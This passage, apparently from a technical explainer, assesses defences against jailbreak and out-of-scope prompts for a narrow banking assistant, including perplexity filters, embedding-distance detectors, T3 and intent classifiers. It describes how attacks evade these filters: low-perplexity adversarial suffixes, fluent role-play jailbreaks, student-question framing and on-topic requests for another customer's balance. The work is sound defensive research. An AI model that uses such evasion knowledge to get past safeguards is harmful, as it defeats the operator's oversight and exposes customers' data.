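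The plain filter wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter 9%. The plain filter's rate ranged from 3% when Falcon computed the perplexity to 11% when Vicuna did. Jain and colleagues consider dropping one in ten legitimate requests untenable, and suggest further checks on high-scoring prompts instead of rejection.

Another test involved an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for a suffix with low perplexity. Such suffixes almost always passed the plain filter and passed the windowed one 20% of the time, but they were hardly more effective than the harmful request alone. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker, who then succeeded 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. These results apply to the search methods of 2023. An attacker can also avoid the trade-off between low perplexity and effectiveness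 by writing normal sentences.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, found, like earlier work, that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but not against one that produces readable text. It also warns that perplexity filters can wrongly flag code, web addresses and mathematics.

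Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity filter on fluent jailbreaks that used role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The filter detected none of them in 3,000 test records. The jailbreaks came from only 100 prompts, so many records repeat the same text. The result also follows partly from the choice of prompts, because Pratap and colleagues define this type of jailbreak as having perplexity in the ordinary range. Still, the prompts were already public, and nobody had tailored them to beat the filter.

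Other research has tried to improve the measurement. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens, which can locate the odd text in the prompt. *Broken-Token* (2025) replaces perplexity with a simpler statistic, characters per token. "What is my balance?" has 19 characters and typically splits into five tokens, or 3.8 characters per token. Encoded text contains few familiar words, so it splits into shorter pieces and the ratio drops. Neither method helps when an attacker writes a fluent sentence.

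A perplexity filter can also disadvantage customers because of the language they write in. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of how to detect machine-written text, notes that GPT-2 was trained mostly on English, which makes its probability estimates weaker and less stable in other languages. If the bank used GPT-2, the filter might flag an ordinary request in Polish because the model's training text contained little Polish.

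### From unusual wording to distance from the whitelist

Perplexity under a general language model measures how unusual a prompt's wording is, without reference to the whitelist. "Write a birthday poem for my sister" is common English, so it gets a low score even though the bank has never approved it. Perplexity also doesn't track meaning, and a typo can raise it far more than reversing the meaning does. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2's perplexity is 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

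The bank can use its whitelist to train or adapt a language model on approved prompts. Perplexity under this model is low for text that resembles the approved prompts and higher for other text, even if it is fluent. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes a similar method for computer logs, which trains a language model on normal log entries and flags a new entry as an attack if its perplexity, given earlier entries, exceeds a threshold. The method assumes that attacks change the vocabulary, syntax or sequence of the entries. Programs generate log entries, which are much more regular than customers' messages, so the method's performance on logs would be weak evidence of how well it works on prompts.

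A fitted model still gives high scores to rare words, even in approved requests. If a customer with an unusual surname asks to log in, the surname raises the perplexity although the request is routine. A likelihood ratio corrects for this by comparing the fitted model with a general one. Dividing the fitted model's perplexity by the general model's gives

exp( (1/*n*) × log [ p(prompt under the general model) / p(prompt under the fitted model) ] )

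provided both models divide the text into the same *n* tokens. The result is above 1 if the general model explains the prompt better and below 1 if the fitted model does. A rare surname lowers the probability under both models, so much of its effect cancels out. The table uses invented figures.

| Prompt | General perplexity | Fitted perplexity | Fitted ÷ general |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is my balance?" | 40 | 5 | 0.125 |
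| A login request with an unusual surname | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| "Write a birthday poem for my sister" | 30 | 240 | 8 |
| A harmful request with a GCG suffix | 4,000 | 6,000 | 1.5 |

The fitted model alone can't separate the login request from the poem, because both score 240. The ratio separates them clearly, but it brings the GCG prompt close to the login request, because gibberish is improbable under both models and that improbability cancels out too. The bank could flag a prompt if either its ratio or its general perplexity is too high.

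Even the two scores together may miss "Log me in, then show me my neighbour's balance too." Nearly all its words and phrases are typical of approved prompts, so a fitted model may well predict it easily. The model also needs plenty of approved prompts. With only a few dozen, it may learn their exact wording and give high scores to honest customers' prompts that are phrased differently.

### A detector for clinical training chats

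A filter can measure qualities that matter in one application instead of counting characters or computing probabilities. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* for 2-Sigma, a platform on which medical students practise by talking to simulated patients. They count a message as a jailbreak if the student tries to steer the model towards unsafe, inappropriate or off-task behaviour. Their definition is therefore close to "outside the approved use", and includes jokes that would be harmless elsewhere.

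The data consisted of 2,302 prompts from 158 conversations. Six people rated each prompt for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. Nguyen and colleagues trained four small language models to predict one rating each, then trained a classifier to decide from their predictions whether a prompt was a jailbreak. The four ratings measure departures from how a student should talk to a patient, but the system is not a pure whitelist filter because the classifier learned from labelled jailbreaks as well as normal prompts.

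Nguyen and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 11 conversations that they had kept out of training. The most accurate was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Judging from its published scores, it caught 50 of the 61 jailbreaks (a true positive rate of 82%) and flagged 17 of the 220 legitimate prompts (a false positive rate of 8%). With so few conversations, these rates could easily be several percentage points higher or lower on new ones.

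Many false positives came from loose or unfinished phrasing. Most of the classifiers flagged "Good for you." because it has no medical content, and "Jimmy you have any kind", which a student apparently sent before finishing the sentence. They also flagged messages that mixed a joke with a proper clinical question. Some labels were doubtful too. Annotators marked "You seem a little disoriented. Does this happen often?" as a jailbreak, although a doctor might well ask it.

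The missed jailbreaks included "Listen to his forehead", which sounds clinical but makes no medical sense, and polite requests for the answers to the exercise. Better predictions of the ratings would have caught only some of them. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the random forest the human ratings instead of predicted ones, it still missed 6 of the 61 jailbreaks and flagged 14 legitimate prompts. A polite request for the diagnosis is professional and medically relevant, and none of the four ratings measures whether the student is supposed to work out the answer himself.

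## How is distance from approved prompts measured in an embedding space?

Embeddings reflect meaning, unlike rules and text statistics, so a filter can use the distance between a new prompt's embedding and those of the approved prompts as its deviation score.

### From a prompt to a score

An encoder is a language model trained to produce embeddings. It turns a text of any length into a fixed number of values, often about a thousand. The bank runs each approved prompt through the encoder once and stores the values as the coordinates of a point. When a customer sends a message, the encoder turns it into another point, and the filter scores the message by that point's position relative to the stored ones.

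Filters usually scale each embedding to length 1 first, so that only its direction counts. For two scaled embeddings *a* and *b*,

‖*a* − *b*‖² = 2 × (1 − cosine similarity of *a* and *b*)

The cosine similarity threshold of 0.8 that Cheema and colleagues used on the chat logs therefore corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √0.4, or about 0.63. Both measures rank a prompt's neighbours in the same order.

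The simplest score is the distance from the new prompt's embedding *z* to the *k*-th nearest approved prompt:

score(*z*) = ‖*z* − *a*₍ₖ₎‖

With *k* = 1, a single bad whitelist entry, such as a jailbreak overlooked in the log, makes the filter approve every prompt close to it. A larger *k* requires several approved prompts nearby, but the filter may then flag a legitimate request that only one or two customers have made before.

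This score treats all directions alike, although approved prompts usually vary more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance allows for that. It uses the mean μ of the approved embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

D(*z*) = √( (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ) )

If the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each coordinate's difference from the mean by that coordinate's standard deviation, then calculates an ordinary (Euclidean) distance.

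As an example with invented figures, suppose an encoder had only two dimensions, one for how chatty a message is and one for how far it strays from the customer's own account. The bank's approved prompts have a mean of (5, 5). Their standard deviation is 2 in the first dimension, because some customers are much chattier than others, but only 0.5 in the second, because nearly all ask about their own account.

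| Prompt | Position | Euclidean distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, so sorry to bother you, but could you possibly tell me what I have left?" | (8, 5) | 3 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
| "What is my neighbour's balance?" | (5, 6.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 |

With a threshold of 2, a filter using Euclidean distance flags the polite customer's prompt but not the nosy customer's, while a filter using Mahalanobis distance does the opposite. The dimensions of real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings, and the word "neighbour's" might move a prompt's embedding only slightly.

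Mahalanobis distance also needs many approved prompts. With 1,024 dimensions, the covariance matrix has 524,800 different entries to estimate, and it has no inverse if the bank has fewer prompts than dimensions. Shrinkage, a common remedy, mixes the estimated matrix with a simple one that has the same variance in every direction. A single mean also works poorly if the bank's login requests and balance requests form two separate clusters. The mean then lies in the empty space between them, and a strange prompt there gets a low score. The bank could instead give each cluster its own mean and covariance, and use the distance to the nearest cluster.

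### The one-class support vector machine

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the approved prompts instead of measuring from their mean, so the approved region can have any shape or consist of several parts. It first needs a measure of similarity, usually

K(*a*, *z*) = exp(−γ ‖*a* − *z*‖²)

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ determines how fast it falls. The machine then adds up the new prompt's similarity to the *n* approved prompts, each with a weight αᵢ, and subtracts a constant ρ:

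f(*z*) = Σ αᵢ K(*aᵢ*, *z*) − ρ

The filter flags the prompt if f(*z*) is negative, so −f(*z*) works as a deviation score. Training finds the weights that minimize Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ K(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*), given that they add up to 1 and each lies between 0 and 1/(ν*n*). This gives more weight to approved prompts with few close neighbours, which tend to lie at the edge of the region. Prompts deep inside the region usually get a weight of 0 and have no effect on the score.

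The operator chooses ν (the Greek letter nu), a number between 0 and 1 that sets the largest share of approved prompts the boundary may leave outside. Any approved prompt outside the boundary gets the maximum weight, 1/(ν*n*), and since the weights add up to 1, at most ν*n* prompts can have it. If the bank has 1,000 approved prompts and sets ν to 0.05, the maximum weight is 0.02 and at most 50 prompts can fall outside. At least a share ν of the prompts must also have a weight above 0. A low ν suits a carefully checked whitelist, while a higher one suits a raw log because it lets the boundary exclude some of the odd entries.

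### Why the centre can be suspicious

In an embedding space with many dimensions, the prompts nearest the centre of the approved ones are often not the safest, because few approved prompts lie there. Suppose each of 1,024 coordinates varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance from the centre averages 1,024, so nearly every point lies about 32 units away, give or take one or two. The probability density is about 10²²² times higher at the centre than at 32 units, but the region around the centre is so small that practically no points fall in it.

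The points therefore form a thin shell, which information theorists call the typical set. Ganguly and colleagues found such a shell in the embeddings of 10,000 Alpaca prompts. A filter that uses only probability density would rate the centre of the shell as the most normal point, although no approved prompt is near it. Similarly, Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models that estimate the likelihood of data can give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than data like their training data. They proposed testing whether data are typical instead of likely.

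Ganguly and colleagues argue that legitimate requests, however varied, occupy a fairly concentrated region of the embedding space. They also assume that attacks must deviate from natural language, so they expect harmful prompts to fall outside the typical set. The Alpaca shell supports the claim about legitimate requests but not the assumption about attacks, since harmful requests in everyday English could lie in the same shell.

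### How T3 works

T3, the method from *Trust the Typical*, learns only from safe prompts. It adapts *Forte* (2024), a method some of the same researchers developed for spotting unusual images. Ganguly and colleagues collected about 40,000 safe prompts, mainly from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats with an assistant. An appendix lists a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, which contains pairs of assistant replies and marks the one people preferred. The paper elsewhere describes even the preferred replies as containing extensive toxic content, so the whitelist may be less clean than the main text suggests.

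Three encoders turn each prompt into three embeddings. For each embedding, T3 calculates four features by drawing balls around points:

| Feature | Ball | What T3 calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Around each approved prompt, out to its *k*-th nearest approved neighbour | 1 if the new prompt lies in at least one ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | The same balls | The number of balls that contain the new prompt, divided by *k* times the number of approved prompts |
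| Recall | Around the new prompt, out to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test | The share of approved prompts inside the ball |
| Coverage | The same ball as for recall | 1 if at least one approved prompt lies inside, otherwise 0 |

Each prompt gets twelve numbers, four from each encoder. T3 learns which combinations are normal for safe prompts, using either a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A prompt with an unusual combination gets a high deviation score. The method needs relatively few examples. Its AUROC was already around 0.90 with about 1,000 safe prompts.

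Ganguly and colleagues prove, for instance, that if a share α of harmful prompts lies outside the region of safe ones, the average precision of harmful prompts tends to 1 − α as the whitelist grows. Harmful prompts inside the region have a precision of 1, as legitimate prompts do. Most of the other proofs also concern averages over many prompts, and a difference in averages can be too small to classify any one prompt.

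### Can T3 score one prompt alone?

Precision and density need only the new prompt and the whitelist. Recall and coverage also need a batch of other prompts under test, because the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour in that batch sets the size of the ball. According to *Forte*, adding recall and coverage turns the method from a single-sample test into a two-sample test, which compares two groups.

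For example, suppose four approved prompts lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 4, *k* is 1, and a new prompt arrives at 1.6. It lies within the ball around the approved prompt at 1, so its precision is 1 and its density is 1/4. If the only other prompt under test is at 2.4, the new prompt's ball has a radius of 0.8 and contains the approved prompt at 1, so recall is 1/4 and coverage is 1. If the other prompt is at 1.7, the radius shrinks to 0.1, and both recall and coverage are 0. The new prompt and the whitelist are the same in both cases, but the new prompt looks much more suspicious in the second because the other prompt under test is more similar to it. If the new prompt arrives alone, its ball has no defined radius.

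The bank could supply a batch by adding each new message to a stock of recent customer messages. It could then compute recall and coverage, but they would barely help it detect a lone attack. Suppose the stock is as large as the whitelist and its messages come from the same population. Each of the new message's nearest neighbours is then as likely to be an approved prompt as a message from the stock, whether the new message is from an honest customer or is an attack, however distant. Recall and coverage therefore have the same distribution in both cases, so the bank can't use them to tell the two apart. They expose an attack only if the batch contains similar attacks, which become its nearest neighbours and shrink its ball.

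The same effect can hurt honest customers. If an airline's bankruptcy causes a rush of refund questions, those messages become each other's nearest neighbours, and recall and coverage drop for all of them. Batch size also matters, because a legitimate prompt's expected recall is *k* divided by the number of prompts under test. With *k* = 5, that is 0.0005 in a batch of 10,000 but about 0.16 in a batch of 32, so a bank would have to fit and run the detector with batches of the same size.

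### What the published figures measure

Ganguly and colleagues report FPR@95 for most of their tests and define it in the usual way, as the share of safe prompts flagged when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones. Their numbers don't fit this definition. One version of T3 scored 22.17% on a test with 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. That score is 133 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 gives it. Another test used 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, and its result of 4.35% is 2 out of 46 but doesn't match any whole number out of 250.

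The published figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts that get through when the filter accepts 95% of safe ones, which is the false negative rate at a false positive rate of about 5%. The next table uses this interpretation, so lower values are better.

| Test set | Harmful texts | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | Best other method in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
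| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 2.5% | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comments on news sites | 20.8% | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | Plainly worded harmful instructions | 15.8% | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| WildGuardMix, human-labelled part | Harmful or adversarial prompts | 38.1% | 36.6% | 59.9% (CIDER) |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | 53.6% | 45.4% | 66.9% (Llama Guard 3) |
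| HarmBench | Harmful requests of many kinds | 67.0% | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
| BeaverTails | Prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers | 78.5% | 87.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| OR-Bench | Toxic prompts | 22.2% | 25.2% | 14.8% (Llama Guard 3) |

Perspective API is a commercial service that rates toxicity. PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 are guard models trained on labelled harmful text. CIDER is another nearest-neighbour method.

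T3 does best on insults and hate speech and worst on harmful requests, which are closer to what a bank's attacker would send. The paper's abstract claims state-of-the-art performance across 18 benchmarks and false positive rates up to 40 times lower than those of specialised safety models. However, another method has a lower false positive rate than T3 in four of the eight rows above. Part of the headline improvement also depends on which competitor T3 is compared with. On Davidson, another set of offensive tweets, the paper compares T3's 3.5% with 61.7% for the "best baseline", a guard model called DuoGuard. Perspective API has 10.7% in the same table, so T3's rate is about a third of its strongest rival's. Several guard models have a rate of 100% because they answer only "safe" or "unsafe", so no suitable threshold can be set for them.

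Ganguly and colleagues present the OR-Bench result as evidence that T3 refuses fewer harmless prompts. If the figures are reversed, however, the test fixed the share of harmless prompts flagged at about 5%, and 22% to 25% is the share of toxic prompts that T3 missed. The test also used 3,500 harmless OR-Bench prompts as the whitelist, so it provides little evidence of how often a filter with a whitelist of general prompts would flag harmless requests that look alarming.

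Much of T3's success depends on features that need a batch of inputs. In a separate comparison on four test sets, the full method missed between 0.1% and 1.6% of harmful texts. With only precision and density, which don't need a batch, it missed between 21% and 35%. The higher range is probably the better guide for a bank that receives one attack among thousands of ordinary messages. None of the four test sets consisted of jailbreaks against a narrow assistant.

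The choice of encoder also affects how well the filter works. Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with larger encoders to check whether a small one had put the rival methods at a disadvantage. T3 still outperformed them, but the share of OffensEval texts it missed rose from about 2% to between 28% and 41%. A bank that changes its encoder would therefore need to retest the whole filter.

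Results across languages were steadier. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages, T3's AUROC lay between 0.95 and 0.98 in all 14 languages tested. DuoGuard did better in several, including English, French and Chinese, but fell to 0.83 in Russian. Because the whitelist was supposedly in English only, the paper attributes T3's consistency to a "language-agnostic geometric signature" of harm. However, the appendix lists OpenAssistant, a multilingual collection, as the source of the safe prompts for this test and mentions no step that removed non-English prompts.

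### Harm or just a different source?

In most of these tests, the safe and harmful texts come from different kinds of sources. The safe ones are mainly instructions and questions to an assistant, whereas OffensEval consists of tweets and Civil Comments of remarks under news articles. A detector that could tell tweets from instructions, but not harmful text from safe text, would still score very well on OffensEval. Running T3 on harmless tweets from the same collection would check for this, since a detector that had only learned to recognise tweets would flag those too.

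Results for simpler methods suggest that this problem is serious. Ganguly and colleagues also tested plain nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance on the embeddings. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 on the six toxicity sets but only 0.42 on AdvBench, where Mahalanobis distance had 0.27. Values below 0.5 mean that the harmful instructions were usually closer to the approved prompts than new safe prompts were. This makes sense if distance mostly reflects style, because AdvBench consists of short, plain commands, much like Alpaca. Mahalanobis distance did far better in an earlier illustration in the paper, separating 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.73 for Euclidean distance.

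T3 itself had an AUROC of about 0.96 on AdvBench, so its features clearly add something. This may be because many AdvBench instructions in the batch resemble each other, which would shrink their balls and lower their recall and coverage even if each instruction looked normal alone. Placing single AdvBench prompts among ordinary ones would test this.

In some of the paper's tests, the safe and harmful data differ less in source. OR-Bench supplied both the safe and the toxic prompts for one test, where T3's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93. This is good evidence that T3 detects more than the source, although the two groups of prompts may still differ in style. In the hh-rlhf test, which used preferred replies as safe data and rejected ones as harmful, no method did noticeably better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues explain that the preferred replies already include profanity and that the two replies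 in a pair often differ by only a few words. The labels are also a poor measure of harm, since a reply may be rejected just for being less helpful.

Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 against HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions, along the lines of "I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction". With 1,250 Dolly prompts as the whitelist, T3 missed only 2 of 46 such attacks. The researchers suggest that the harmful intent leaves unusual patterns in the text. But the student framing may itself be rare in Dolly, so T3 may have detected the framing instead. A fair control would be 46 innocent student questions in the same form.

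For a narrow assistant, sensitivity to topic is partly an advantage. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the whitelist and tried to detect texts about philosophy, literature or cooking, nearly every method, including simple ones, separated the two almost perfectly. The bank could expect similar success in detecting requests for birthday poems and recipes. But a request for a neighbour's balance is on topic, and distance is least reliable where safe and harmful prompts overlap.

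*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines the same weakness in evaluations for models that accept both images and text. Two basic detectors were fitted to 414 harmless examples from one benchmark, then tested on the rest of that benchmark and on attacks from three others. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.994 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.964, both better than JailDAM, a more elaborate detector that also learns only from harmless data. The paper treats these scores as a sign of the test's limits, because it reports that such detectors confuse malicious intent with unfamiliar input and so reject many legitimate prompts of a kind they haven't seen.

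### Adding harmful examples

A filter can also measure a prompt's distance to harmful prompts. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) reports that, similarly, in image inspection, comparing a picture with both "normal bottle" and "anomalous bottle" worked better than comparing it with "normal bottle" alone.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* applies this idea to prompts. Its method, RCS, takes the embedding from a middle layer of the model that will answer the prompt, so the operator needs access to the model's internals. A small trained network then compresses the embedding to 256 values in a way that pulls harmless and harmful examples apart. One version of the score is

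score(*z*) = distance to the nearest harmless cluster − distance to the nearest harmful cluster

using Mahalanobis distance for both. The other version replaces the clusters with the 50th nearest harmless and harmful examples. If the airline customer's question lies 6 units from the nearest harmless cluster and 9 from the nearest harmful one, its score is −3, whereas a filter that used only the first distance might flag it. To choose the layer, the paper used pairs of harmless and malicious prompts with almost the same wording, which keeps topic and style from explaining the difference.

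Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, present a similar method called JDPI, which works on text with a separate encoder. They first train the encoder on labelled pairs so that harmful prompts move closer to each other and away from harmless ones. They then group each class into clusters and use the cluster centres as prototypes. With *d*ₕ as the cosine distance from a new prompt to the nearest harmful prototype and *d*ᵦ as the distance to the nearest harmless one, the harmfulness score is

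p = exp(−*d*ₕ/T) / ( exp(−*d*ₕ/T) + exp(−*d*ᵦ/T) )

T controls how sharply the score changes as a prompt moves from one class to the other. At equal distances, p is 0.5.

The labels make a large difference when the test data come from the same source as the training data. On WildGuardMix, JDPI flagged 5.0% of harmless prompts and missed 6.6% of harmful ones, while T3 missed about 37% of harmful prompts in the human-labelled part at a similar false positive rate. The comparison is rough because Ganguly and colleagues counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even if its purpose was innocent, and took their safe prompts from outside WildGuardMix. Qiu and Li had also trained their encoder on thousands of labelled WildGuardMix prompts.

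Much of that accuracy disappears on unfamiliar data. Qiu and Li trained the detector on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three. On average, it flagged 32.6% of harmless prompts and missed 26.1% of harmful ones. Using labelled attacks also weakens default deny, because a prompt far from the whitelist can still pass if it is even further from the known attacks. The bank could prevent this by also flagging any prompt beyond a fixed distance from the whitelist, but it would then flag some unfamiliar legitimate requests that the harmful examples had helped it accept.

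## How do trained classifiers and guard models judge whether a prompt is in scope?

A distance can show that a prompt is unusual, but the bank wants to know whether the prompt asks for something its assistant is meant to do. A trained classifier learns to judge this from labelled examples, while a guard model can judge it from a written instruction alone.

### Intent classifiers that can answer "none of these"

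An intent classifier gives each listed intent *j* a number *sⱼ*, which is higher the better the prompt fits. It then turns these numbers into probabilities:

p*ⱼ* = exp(*sⱼ*) / Σ exp(*sₖ*)

A classifier trained only on "check balance" and "log in" assigns them probabilities that add up to 1, whatever the customer types. If "Write a birthday poem for my sister" scores 2 for "check balance" and −1 for "log in", the classifier assigns a 95% probability to "check balance". It needs a "none of these" option to reject such prompts.

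*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) measured how well classifiers recognize out-of-scope queries. For its dataset, CLINC150, crowd workers wrote 22,500 queries covering 150 intents in ten areas such as banking and travel, and 1,200 queries that fit none of the intents, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Some of the out-of-scope queries were mistakes by workers who had meant to write for a listed intent. Others came from tasks designed to produce out-of-scope queries, but only about 69% of the results were out of scope, so people who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

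In CLINC150, the in-scope and out-of-scope queries have the same style and often similar topics, so a classifier can't separate them by style alone. Many of the tests of T3 are weaker in this respect because their safe and harmful texts came from different kinds of sources.

Larson and colleagues tried three ways of detecting out-of-scope queries. The table gives the results for BERT, a 2018 Google language model, which had the highest in-scope accuracy. Recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the classifier recognised.

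| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| A 151st intent, "out of scope", learned from 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| The same, learned from 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| A threshold on the highest probability | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Two stages, first in or out of scope, then the intent | 94.4% | 46.5% |

The chatbot toolkit Rasa had the highest recall of any classifier, 66%, with 250 out-of-scope examples. The kind of example mattered as well as the number. When the researchers added 14,750 sentences from Wikipedia to the out-of-scope examples for the two-stage method, BERT's recall was only 40.4%. Wikipedia sentences don't look much like messages to a chatbot, so they probably do little to help a classifier distinguish in-scope messages from out-of-scope ones.

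If a whitelist filter is supposed to flag everything out of scope, its true positive rate is the out-of-scope recall. In-scope accuracy gives only an upper limit on the false positive rate, because mixing up two approved intents also lowers accuracy. If a classifier mistakes a login request for a balance request, the chatbot gives the wrong answer, but the filter is right to let the query through. BERT's in-scope accuracy of 96.9% therefore means that it flagged at most 3.1% of the legitimate queries. It let through about 60% of the out-of-scope queries.

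Later models have improved on those results. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the version of CLINC150 with 250 out-of-scope examples. They compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, which received only the names of the intents and the option to answer "out of scope".

| Model | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | In-scope queries flagged |
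|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained | 96.0% | 58.1% | About 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 89.2% | 85.6% | About 3.5% |

The last column follows from their F1 scores. F1 combines recall *R* with precision *P*, the share of flagged queries that really are out of scope:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Claude's F1 of 0.850 and recall of 0.856 imply a precision of about 0.844. It caught 856 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries, so it must have flagged about 1,014 queries in all (856 / 0.844). The other 158 were in scope, which gives a false positive rate of about 3.5% (158 / 4,500).

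So Claude caught far more out-of-scope queries but also flagged far more legitimate ones. RoBERTa might have caught more if Rodrigues and Vas had adjusted it to flag 3.5% of the legitimate queries, but their paper doesn't report that comparison. CLINC150 has also been public since 2019, so Claude may have seen some of it in training.

A prompted model is easier to change than a trained classifier. Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 intents between two imaginary applications and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% there and 0% on the second, because it could only answer with intents from the first. Claude scored about 94% on both when given the relevant list. The 0% follows from the design of the test, but it illustrates a drawback of trained classifiers. If the bank adds "report a lost card" to its whitelist, it has to collect new examples and train the classifier again, whereas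 a prompted model needs only one more line of text. The classifier is much faster, however. RoBERTa typically took 2.4 milliseconds per query and Claude almost a second.

### A classifier that reads the scope

A small classifier can avoid this retraining if it receives the scope along with the prompt. Chua and colleagues' off-topic filter takes a system prompt, which sets the scope, and a user prompt, and judges whether the user prompt is relevant to the system prompt. If the system prompt describes a travel assistant, a question about cheap hotels in Paris is on-topic and a request to fix Python code is off-topic. If it describes a programming assistant, the same classifier should give the opposite answers.

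The classifier must be trained on pairs of system and user prompts from many applications to learn relevance in general. Chua and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write over two million pairs, producing each system prompt together with on-topic and off-topic user prompts. They gave the model random words, real examples of system prompts and varying lengths to make the pairs more diverse.

They trained two kinds of classifier on these pairs. The bi-encoder embeds the system prompt and the user prompt separately. Additional layers then relate the two results and compress each into a single list of numbers, and a final layer uses both lists to classify the user prompt as in or out of scope. The cross-encoder joins the two texts and processes them together, so it can relate "balance" in the customer's message to "account enquiries" in the system prompt from the start. Both took about 0.03 seconds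 per pair on a modest graphics processor.

The next table compares them with other methods on 17,201 synthetic pairs that Chua and colleagues held out from training. Precision and recall again refer to the prompts the filter should flag.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked whether the prompts are related | 0.95 | 0.99 |
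| GPT-4o, told in its system prompt to ignore irrelevant prompts | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Nearest neighbours, with three on-topic and three off-topic examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity of the two embeddings | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| ColBERT, a search model that compares texts word by word | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| The cross-encoder before training on the pairs | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Cosine similarity missed more than half of the off-topic prompts. A description of an assistant and a question to it are different kinds of text, so the similarity of their embeddings is a poor guide to whether the question fits the description. Training clearly helps, but GPT-4o mini did nearly as well without it. The trained classifiers' advantage over GPT-4o mini was mainly higher precision (fewer false alarms). All the classifiers tended to do slightly worse on shorter prompts, which contain less information, and many of the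 bank's customers would write just a few words.

Chua and colleagues also ran the two classifiers on prompts from outside their dataset.

| Test set | Measure | Cross-encoder | Bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Precision | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| JailbreakBench | Recall | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| HarmBench | Recall | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| TrustLLM | Recall | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Harmful prompts specific to Singapore | Recall | 0.74 | 0.86 |

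The cross-encoder did better than the other classifier on synthetic prompts but worse on every external test, so the bank would have chosen the wrong classifier for the external prompts if it had relied on the synthetic scores. The last three sets contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would have a recall of 1.00 on them.

Pairing harmful prompts with random system prompts makes these tests even easier. Chua and colleagues did this because they reason that a harmful prompt is off-topic for any reasonable business application. A travel assistant, for example, might receive a request for bomb-making instructions. The results are weak evidence of how well a filter detects harmful requests that suit the application, such as a request to a bank's assistant for a neighbour's balance.

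JailbreakBench also includes harmless prompts, and the paper doesn't explain how it chose system prompts for them. If that choice was also random, most of the harmless prompts were off-topic too. The classifier should then have flagged them under the paper's definition, but the precision figure counts those flags as errors.

### What synthetic prompts leave untested

GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the main test, so a classifier could score well by learning how GPT-4o writes off-topic prompts. Chua and colleagues checked for this with pairs from other models. On 29,635 pairs written by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the cross-encoder still had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.94. It therefore doesn't rely on GPT-4o's habits alone, but language models may share habits that customers don't have. A model asked to write an off-topic prompt tends to choose something plainly unrelated, such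 as asking a travel assistant for Python code. Real customers also ask about things that are nearly in scope, and they leave words out.

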